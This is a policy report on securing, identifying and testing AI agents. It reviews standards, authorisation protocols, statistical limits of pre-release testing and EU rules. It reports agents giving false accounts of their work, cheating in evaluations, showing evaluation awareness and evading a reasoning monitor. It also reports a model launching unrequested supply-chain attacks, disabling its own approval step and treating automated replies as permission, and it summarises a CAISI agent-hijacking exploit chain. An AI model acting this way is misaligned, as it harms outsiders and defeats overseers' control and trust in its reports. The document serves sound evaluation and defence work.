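The NCSC's own advice of May 2026, a short summary, recommends least privilege, temporary credentials, monitoring and a plan for incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The advice also recommends against deploying an agent whose actions the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain. The principle is sensible, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company "understands" its agent. The August advice, which the NCSC intends to replace with formal guidance, is more concrete,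 especially on networks and on being able to halt an agent immediately.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, comes closest to a standard that an assessor can use. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and a companion specification covers how to assess conformance. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. The earlier version contained 72 items that an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

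ETSI wrote the standard for AI systems in general. Its definitions include "prompt" and "guardrails" but neither "agent" nor "tool", and it defines an AI system by outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. In a post reproduced by New Business, the NCSC nevertheless considers the standard to cover agents. According to AI News, one provision requires developers to restrict functionality to reduce opportunities for attack. An assessor could use this provision to ask why an agent that pays suppliers can also edit the supplier list. But the assessor would have to think of that question, and a different assessor might accept the company's explanation.

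NIST has two relevant projects, both voluntary for private companies. Its control overlays for AI adapt SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and its Cyber AI Profile applies the more general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The overlays are the more promising basis for a test because they can set values that many controls in the catalogue leave open, such as how often to review access. A profile describes intended results and leaves more of the method to the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum considers the underlying NIST documents still useful for securing infrastructure, but notes that the Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014 and was not designed for today's agents.

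The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists risks that can help a company decide what to test, and *Careful adoption* recommends OWASP's work for that purpose. But the list doesn't set requirements that a company could comply with. It also came too late for the drafting of prEN 18282, the document most likely to acquire legal weight in the EU. Nannini and colleagues report that the working documents did not yet reflect it.

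The Frontier Model Forum's brief surveys developers' practices and open problems. It repeatedly advises companies to weigh security against usability, which is reasonable, though the Forum's members sell agents and have an interest in keeping them useful. In Canada, researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, wrote federal guidelines on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) describes the guidelines as recommendations.

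| Document | Main contribution for agents | Force | Can a tester use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption*, six agencies, May 2026 | Detailed controls on access, tools and approval | Recommendation | For some items; no pass marks |
| NCSC advice, May 2026 | Short list of basic precautions | Recommendation | Only after the company makes it specific |
| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Network limits and the ability to halt an agent | Recommendation, until formal guidance replaces it | For several items |
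| EN 304 223, December 2025 | General security requirements for AI systems | Voluntary standard | Yes, with a companion specification |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Existing security controls and goals, adapted to AI | Voluntary for private companies | More easily with the overlays |
| OWASP list, December 2025 | Names the main risks | Reference | As a guide to what to test |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, June 2026 | Survey of developers' practices | None | No |
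| Canadian guidelines, December 2026 | Limits on access and damage | Recommendation | Depends on how a company applies them |

The usual argument for general standards is that no single rule suits every company. That argument is stronger here because designs such as CaMeL are new, and a standard that prescribed one of them could soon be out of date.

A requirement could avoid most of this difficulty by prescribing a result, for example that the system must refuse any payment to an account that a person has not approved, whatever the model outputs. A tester could then bypass the model, send forbidden payment orders directly to the harness and see whether any get through, without having to write a malicious invoice that gets past the model or estimate how often one would succeed. Because ordinary software enforces the rule, a pass would remain valid when the company changes the model, as long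 as the rules, the harness and the agent's access stay the same.

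## How can an outside system tell whose agent it is dealing with?

Often it can't, because a valid key, a password or what looks like an ordinary browser may have a person, a script or an AI agent behind it. To know whom it is dealing with, a bank or website needs the answers to four questions:

- Is this a person or software?
- If it is software, which agent is it, and who runs it?
- For whom is it acting?
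- What did that person or company authorise it to do?

When people log in to their own accounts, a password settles all four questions reasonably well. But suppose the finance director gives the invoice agent her own bank login. The bank correctly identifies only whose account it is. It mistakes the agent for a person and lets it do everything the director is allowed to do, including things she never meant to delegate.

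NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes this kind of credential sharing as a common way to get agents working and warns that it makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. In Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, the head of Vouched, a company that sells tools for identifying agents, says that agents log in with people's usernames and passwords and that websites cannot tell them from people. Vouched puts agents at between 0.5% and 16% of its customers' incoming traffic, a range too wide to reveal much about any particular site.

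NIST's specialists want every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Microsoft's Payables Agent already has its own user identity, but this mainly helps Microsoft's customer. An outside bank or supplier needs something it can check for itself.

### What the existing protocols can express

SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity. A company's accounting software could use that identity to confirm that a request came from the invoice agent and not from the payroll system. An outside bank could use the identity only if it had agreed to trust whoever issued it.

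OpenID Connect identifies people. When a finance director signs in, a login service issues a signed identity token that records who she is and when she signed in. If she signs in at nine in the morning and her agent sends a payment at three, the token shows that she signed in, but not that she wanted the payment.

OAuth 2.0 deals with permission. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the finance director to the bank's login page.
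2. She signs in there and agrees that the agent may send payments. The agent never receives her password.
3. The bank issues an access token to the agent, with an expiry time and a list of permissions known as scopes.
4. The agent attaches the token to each payment order, and the bank checks it.

The bank can now tell the agent from the director and cancel the agent's access without locking her out. But a scope may be as broad as "payments", and anyone who gets hold of an ordinary token can use it. An extension called DPoP makes the sender prove that it also holds a particular private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

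| What the agent presents | Person or software? | Which agent? | For whom? | Authorised to do what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director's password | Looks like a person | Unknown | The director | Everything she may do |
| A fixed key from the bank | Probably software | Unknown if several programs share the key | The account holder | Usually broad access |
| A SPIFFE identity | Software | Known, if the bank trusts the issuer | Unknown | Unknown |
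| An OpenID Connect identity token | A person signed in at some point | Only the program she signed in to | The person who signed in | Unknown |
| An OAuth access token | Usually software | The registered program | Usually the person who agreed | The scopes |

### One payment through a chain of agents

Suppose a company, through its finance director, authorises its invoice agent to pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros each. The invoice agent asks a sub-agent run by a payments firm to pay the stationery supplier 1,400 euros, and the sub-agent sends the order to the bank. Ideally, the bank could see that the company, the invoice agent and the sub-agent were all involved, and that the sub-agent had permission to make only this payment.

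The quickest method is for the invoice agent to give its own token to the sub-agent, but then the bank can't tell that the sub-agent exists, and the sub-agent can pay any approved supplier. A better method is an OAuth extension called Token Exchange, in which the invoice agent trades its token for a new one that names the company as the party being represented and the sub-agent as the party now acting. The new token can also list earlier parties in the chain, but under the specification that list is only informational, and recipients should not base access decisions on it. The bank could record that the invoice agent had been involved, but if it distrusted an intermediate agent, it would need some other basis for refusing the order.

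Authority should also narrow as it passes down the chain of agents. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a system request permission to send "1,400 euros to this account" instead of permission for "payments". Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry such limits from one agent to the next.

Withdrawing authority midway is harder because many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. If the sub-agent gets a one-hour token at 11:59 and the finance director stops everything at noon, the sub-agent might be able to keep paying until 12:59. With five-minute tokens, it would have to stop by 12:04, but it would need a new token 12 times an hour, and payments would halt whenever the issuer was offline. Token Exchange lets implementers decide whether cancelling the first token also cancels the tokens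 derived from it.

Tang and Saadé recommend that investigators be able to reconstruct how authority passed through a system, as well as what each agent did. They would also make authorisation depend on how the agent behaves, so that an operator could withdraw it when the signs of risk change. This matters because, as a reader commented below NIST's article, one can lose track of whether an agent is doing what somebody originally authorised even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the OAuth group's charter text provides for work with another group, WIMSE, on identities that pass through several services.

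### NIST's project

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry about many of these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They also ask about combined data, because an agent might read several files that its user is allowed to see and produce a summary that the user is not allowed to see.

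The proposed project would first cover agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agents and most of the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the initial work. This is a sensible place to start, but the project would help the invoice company manage access to its own accounting software well before it helped a supplier's website deal with an unknown agent.

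The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that builds digital-identity software, says it wants authorisation policies to be signed documents that different systems can verify independently. An agent that needs more permission would send a request that a person can understand without having followed the task. For the invoice agent, the request might contain the invoice, the new account number and the reason the existing permission is too narrow.

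NIST's article draws on these responses and concludes that organisations should build on the identity standards they already have. It describes consumer agents as the harder case, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity.

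According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by mid-November NIST had published a summary of the comments and replaced the fixed comment period with continuous feedback. It had not yet published the project description. NIST plans to produce a practice guide, which would show companies how to combine existing standards but would not require banks or agent developers to use them.

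### What the agent protocols leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, mostly relies on the standards described above. Booth and colleagues note that MCP uses OAuth as its main authorisation method and follows the draft of a newer version, OAuth 2.1. It therefore shares OAuth's difficulties with long chains and late cancellations. Authorisation was also optional in the versions published in 2025.

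MCP gives the bank and the agent a common way to exchange a request and a token. The bank still has to decide which permissions exist, how long they last, and whether a payment needs a different permission from a balance check, so two banks that support MCP could give the same agent very different powers.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, for requesting more information from the user in the middle of a task. This is useful when an invoice is ambiguous, but someone could also use it to ask for the user's password, and the agent could then impersonate that user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, according to NIST's article, but the warning helps only if developers follow it.

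The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another, so the invoice agent might use it to reach the payments firm's sub-agent. An A2A agent publishes a description of itself, including the login methods it accepts. The receiving agent's operator decides what a caller may do after logging in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 20 supported MCP and six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

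### Signed visits to websites

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their internet address and their "user-agent string", a name the visiting software gives itself. But anybody can copy a name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share a block of addresses. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group, chartered in October 2025, is developing a cryptographic alternative. Its main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, is by Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the key's address in them, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

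A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show whether the operator is honest, who the agent is acting for or whether anyone authorised the request. If several agents sign the same request, their signatures are evidence that they were all involved, but Meunier and Major state that this does not express authorisation, delegation or consent. The draft also has no way to revoke a key. An operator can remove a stolen key from its list, but a website may keep accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list.

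The minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the contents of a form. Someone who intercepts a signed request could therefore reuse the signature for another request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Agents may also sign the page and the contents. The minimum signature is good enough for reading public pages, but a site that accepts orders or official forms would be wise to require one that covers the page and the contents too.

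The working group covers only websites intended for people, which includes a supplier's site but not the bank's payment interface. It also does not cover authentication of the user behind the agent. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a machine-readable card on which an operator can state an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, though the purpose would be the operator's own claim.

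Signing is voluntary, and the draft is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. If Anthropic's agent had signed its false tip to the Philadelphia police, they could have checked the signature and known whom to call without waiting 81 days. Signatures would have done little against the agents that broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials.

The working group is also behind schedule. It was supposed to submit its authentication standard for final review by April 2026 and its operational guidance by August. The September 2026 draft is the first version the group has adopted. It replaced an individual draft last revised in August.

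### Must an agent identify itself, and may a website refuse it?

AI agents do not yet have a common way to identify themselves to outside systems. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied had published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a website could check. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, not from tests, so some agents may behave differently from their documentation.

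The EU's duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system does little to help websites, because an agent that requests a page is interacting with a web server rather than a person.

Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. Developers of six agents in the Index state that their crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, follow it. Agents that carry out a task for a user often ignore such rules, and the developer of one, Browser Use, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". For 16 agents, the Index found no clear statement about robots.txt, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, or other methods of access.

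It is doubtful whether robots.txt applies when the invoice agent opens a single page to find a supplier's phone number. Staufer and colleagues point out that web protocols such as robots.txt were designed for crawlers, and that website owners may have no way to negotiate or check terms with an agent's developer. A site can still block the agent or forbid it in the terms of use, but courts would have to decide whether those terms bind the agent's user.

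Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and that robots.txt should not restrict them. The argument has some merit, because the finance clerk may open the supplier's website, and it seems odd to forbid software from opening the same page at the clerk's request. If websites could easily refuse particular agents, a shop might also block agents that compare prices and admit only its own.

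Website owners have practical reasons to object to automated traffic, because they pay for it and have to deal with mistaken orders and false reports. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites reports that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and that more than half of the traffic Cloudflare sees is automated. These figures include crawlers as well as agents. Cloudflare documented Perplexity crawlers that did not declare themselves and used generic browser names to avoid blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

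The comparison with a human assistant also partly supports the site owners. An assistant who goes to the bank for an employer has to show identification and written authority before moving money, though anyone can read a shop's price list without either. Requiring an agent to identify itself is a smaller demand than excluding it, but a site can easily exclude an agent that has identified itself. This gives developers a reason to keep their agents looking like Chrome, which leaves site owners with cruder methods, such as blocking whole ranges of IP addresses.

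### The privacy cost

A website that can recognise the same agent at every visit can also record what its user does. If the invoice company's agent has its own key, a supplier might notice that the company has started looking at a rival's product pages on the same marketplace. The risk is greater for someone who runs a personal agent with a personal key, since the sites it visits could compare their records. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify an individual and suggest using a role or company name instead. They add that an agent that is not meant to identify itself should not use their protocol.

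Rescorla and Barnes propose a way for an agent to show that it has approval without revealing which agent it is. The operator first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a real company. The agent then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the agent holds the anchor's endorsement and reveals nothing else about it. In return, the agent gets a credential for a limited number of visits. The website learns which anchor vouched for the agent but cannot use the credential to link one visit to the next. The proof also contains a code that stays the same for a given site and period, to stop an agent from collecting several credentials with one endorsement.

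The site loses some control in exchange. It can limit the number of requests and turn away agents without an endorsement, but it can't use the method to block a particular agent or audit what that agent did. If registration is cheap, a dishonest operator can register many times, and an honest operator's internet address may still reveal its identity. Rescorla and Barnes describe the draft as early work that has not had significant security analysis.

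If the false homicide tip had come with such a credential, the police would have known that some organisation had approved the sender, but not whom to call. A bank cannot accept that anonymity for a payment, and it has to know its customer in any case. A company looking up a supplier's phone number has a much better claim to anonymity, and the supplier has little need to know who is visiting its website.

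## Do tests before release show how a connected agent will behave?

Tests before release can show that an agent sometimes does something harmful, but they are much worse at showing that it almost never will, which is what the invoice agent's bank would want to know. Each result also comes from a particular combination of model, harness, tools, permissions and surroundings, and may no longer hold if the company changes any of them.

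### A model and the system around it

Someone testing only the model might show it a forged invoice and ask whether the company should pay. Someone testing the system would run the whole agent against a copy of the bank's interface, with the forgery among 50 genuine invoices, and check which payments it makes. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because in the second nobody tells it that an invoice is forged. It can also fail the first while the system passes the second, if the harness blocks payments to unapproved accounts.

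Some flaws matter only in the whole system. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent as a finished product and found two security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would have missed the two flaws, and a conventional security test might well have dismissed them.

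Test conditions also affect the result. In December 2026 the UK's AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thought that better software around the models or a bigger budget could have improved their results. The test measured what the models can do when told to attack, not how an agent behaves when given an ordinary task such as paying invoices.

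Customers seldom see test results for the whole system. The AI Agent Index found that the developers of 25 of 30 prominent agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 agents had no information on testing by outsiders. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published evaluation of their safety as agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine of the 30 had published capability benchmarks. A researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that many developers concentrate on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but the invoice company's bank couldn't use those results.

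### The same tasks, tested twice

In July 2025, an international network of government AI institutes published a joint test of agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody attacked them. The institutes of Singapore and Korea followed up in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 ordinary office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day, handling a refund and booking a flight.

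Each institute designed six of the tasks, but both ran all 12, using test software they had built independently. Each institute tested three models ten times per task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs by answering 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task, some about whether the agent had done the job correctly and others about whether it had handled the data safely. The institutes made the questions as factual as they could, for example by asking whether any email contained an API key (a password for software).

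The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every requirement, excluding 17 runs that Singapore's software cut off at a length limit.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

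Most of the paired results are close. The exception is model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is bigger than chance would usually produce in 60 runs each. On Korea's tasks, model B was the most accurate in Singapore's runs, but model A was the most accurate in Korea's, so a company choosing a model for its accuracy would have picked a different one depending on which institute's results it used.

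The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety requirements, so a typical bad run contained only one or a few faults, though one can be enough to cause harm. In one task, a pushy customer whose delivery was late asked for the names and prices of the company's suppliers. In Singapore's runs, two of the models did this task correctly all ten times but broke at least one safety requirement each time. They would have scored full marks on a test that measured only task success.

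In another run, an agent booking a flight pressed the "Pay" button and, without looking at the next page, claimed to see a message confirming the payment. The page still showed the payment form. The agent then added the flights to the user's calendar. An invoice agent that did the same could mark an invoice as paid after the bank had rejected the payment.

Human reviewers checked a 10% sample of the grading and agreed with the grading model's verdict on 99.3% of the requirements in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In one case where they disagreed, an agent had to summarise reports of software problems and remove anything sensitive, but it read only the titles. The grading model marked this as safe because nothing had leaked, while the human reviewer thought that the agent's handling of sensitive text had not been tested. An agent can look safe because it never gets far enough to do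 any damage. Baek and colleagues left such untested requirements out of the safety scores and counted them separately. These requirements made up 19.1% of the safety requirements for model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's runs.

### Agents that know an action is risky

A cheaper kind of test would be to ask the model whether an action is dangerous. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, show why this doesn't work. They collected 328 records in which an agent had done something risky in a simulation, for instance deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether anyone needed them. From each record they made three tests:

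1. The model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
2. The model reads the detailed record, including every tool call, and answers the same question.
3. The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action, and another model grades what it does next.

The models recognised more than 98% of the risks in the first test and between 60% and 88% in the second. In the third, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

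Earlier agents had gone wrong in all of these cases, so the third result does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Every case was also risky, so a model that labelled everything risky would have scored 100% in the first two tests. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

More recent tests show a similar gap, though. In the refund task from Singapore and Korea, an agent reasoned that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, sent them to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. The 98% figure may also overstate how reliably models recognise risks. Koch and Wellbrock cite a benchmark in which leading models without special safeguards spotted fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites.

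Tang and colleagues also tried some remedies, and the results depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-4o alone passed 9.1% of the third test. With safety instructions, it passed 53.6%. When a second copy of GPT-4o criticised each proposed action before the agent could take it, the agent passed 72.3%. A certificate that named only the model would be the same for all three agents.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

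After the July incident in its own tests, AISI built a simulation to find out how often OpenAI's models would attack outsiders without being asked to. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The model received a difficult security challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack, and usually a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, but another model simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real person was at risk. AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios five times.

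In some runs, the model tried to solve the challenge by planting malicious code in an outside open-source project, though nobody had suggested doing so. GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their length limit while the model was still trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. OpenAI's filters against harmful cyber activity, which would probably have blocked much of this, were turned off.

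The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra acted against outsiders. It did so in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had provoked it most often in early testing. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs. The instructions in AISI's 122 live runs in July contained no explicit rule about using the internet.

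In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Souly and colleagues point out that such replies are standard in tests of agents. If the invoice agent's harness sent a similar reply by default, its approval step would approve every request.

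OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two newer models the other way round. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra switched off the approval of individual actions and then scheduled an automated job.

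Both rankings could be correct. AISI wrote scenarios likely to provoke one kind of behaviour, while OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehaviour over a much larger set of tasks. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. Asking which model is safer therefore makes little sense without naming the tasks, and neither test shows much about how either model would behave when paying invoices.

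### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

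| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

(With only ten runs the approximation is poor, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

For example, model B met every safety requirement in all 60 runs of Singapore's tasks, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of one run in 20. When Korea ran the same tasks, one of the 60 runs contained a safety failure.

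The invoice company handles 100 invoices a day. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean a wrong payment about every four years, which the bank might accept. To support a claim that the rate is that low, the company would need 300,000 runs without a failure, or about 12 years of its own invoices. If one run fails, the company would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

For short tasks, this is feasible in a simulation. If a payment takes two minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish 300,000 runs in just over four days. Long tasks can be far more expensive. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's network test cost $168, and at that price 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

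A small test can easily miss a failure that matters. An agent that pays the wrong account once in 10,000 invoices has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a mistake. If 100 companies then each use it to pay 100 invoices per working day, it will make an average of one wrong payment a day across them.

### Why live use breaks the assumptions

The rule of three works only if the test runs are independent and resemble live use. Repeating the same tasks doesn't meet these conditions. If a tester reaches 300,000 runs by giving the agent the same 100 invoices 3,000 times each, the results mainly show how it handles those 100 invoices. Failures tend to cluster, as in the delivery task, where two models went wrong every time. Even if the tester picked the 100 invoices at random and the agent never failed, it could still get up to 3% of the company's invoices wrong every time.

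The 300,000 runs tested the agent as it was at the time, so an agent with a new tool or skill file has no test record. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant, for instance if the new tool only converts currencies, but somebody has to make that argument and check it. Attackers make the test results an even less reliable guide to later behaviour, because they look for an invoice that fools the agent and then send it again.

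The model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an open-source agent it had put in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from the results. A model that behaves better than it would in live use will look too safe. But a model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the flight-booking task, one agent couldn't open the booking site, decided that it was in a demonstration, and invented a reservation. Souly and colleagues believe that awareness of the simulation may explain some of Astra's attacks. However, Astra also stated in places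 that the people it was dealing with were real, or that it should act as if they were.

Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, but this may become less reliable. According to the news site Forkast, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the relevant cases when the model was told to evade oversight, compared with nearly 100% for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its own tests and warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

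A more realistic test would reduce the problem, but the most realistic test gives the agent a live internet connection, so its mistakes can affect people outside the test.

### What a common test method would have to fix

NIST's general frameworks are not much help here, because they recommend testing but set no number of runs and no pass mark. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which seemingly small choices in benchmark design made agents look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms. An agent that succeeds in 30% of tasks could appear to succeed in 60%.

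Two companies could therefore both follow NIST's advice and publish results that nobody can compare. A common method would have to specify at least the following points, or require testers to report what they chose for each.

| Choice | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| System under test | The model version, harness, skill files and safeguards that customers will get |
| Environment | A copy of the bank's interface that sometimes rejects orders or loses the connection |
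| Permissions and instructions | The same credentials, payment limits and wording as in live use |
| Tasks and runs | The number of different invoices, how the tester chose them, and how often each one ran |
| Time and computing power | The same limits as in live use |
| Judge | The simulated bank's own record of payments; people check a sample of anything a model grades |
| Side effects | Every email, edit and web request, as well as the payment |

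The limit on computing power in a test is easy to overlook. AISI has found that raising it changes how capable an agent appears, so a test with a low limit might miss harmful actions that take many steps.

Side effects matter partly because agents cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested attempted to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. It defines cheating as trying to reach the goal through actions that are outside the task's scope or prohibited by the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a figure of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test records only whether the agent reached the goal, a successful cheat raises its score. For this reason, AISI has people review the transcripts of its published capability tests, but that would be hard to do for 300,000 runs. For the invoice agent, software could at least check every run for payments,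 emails and edits that the task didn't call for, and a person could review the runs it flags.

A shared method also makes the test easier to prepare for. If every developer knows the 500 test invoices, a model may learn to handle those and little else. The method could be public while the invoices stay secret and change regularly, but this would make one year's results harder to compare with the next year's.

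## Which rules apply while an agent is still being trained and tested?

Few binding AI-specific rules apply while a developer is still training and testing an agent. Product laws mostly take effect when a company puts a product on the market, but most of the documented incidents of 2026 happened before that, or in tests unconnected with any sale. Until release, the people an agent might reach depend for protection mainly on general law, developers' own policies and, since October 2026, voluntary guidance from three US agencies.

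### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies.

The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, so the term probably doesn't cover every test that reaches the internet. A month-long trial of the invoice company's agent on genuine invoices would qualify. OpenAI's July tests probably would not, because OpenAI intended the environment to be closed and was measuring a dangerous ability, not trying out a product. Even for the invoice agent, few requirements would apply, because the Act's detailed conditions for such trials, including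 a test plan that an authority approves, concern high-risk systems.

The duties on model developers start somewhat earlier. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, so a model that is never released may fall outside these duties altogether. This was probably true of the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

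OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a risk assessment that "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development". This wording makes it hard to tell when OpenAI considers an assessment during development mandatory.

### Safeguards tied to capability

Developers began publishing their own rules for dangerous models in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies committed to such rules at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by March 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

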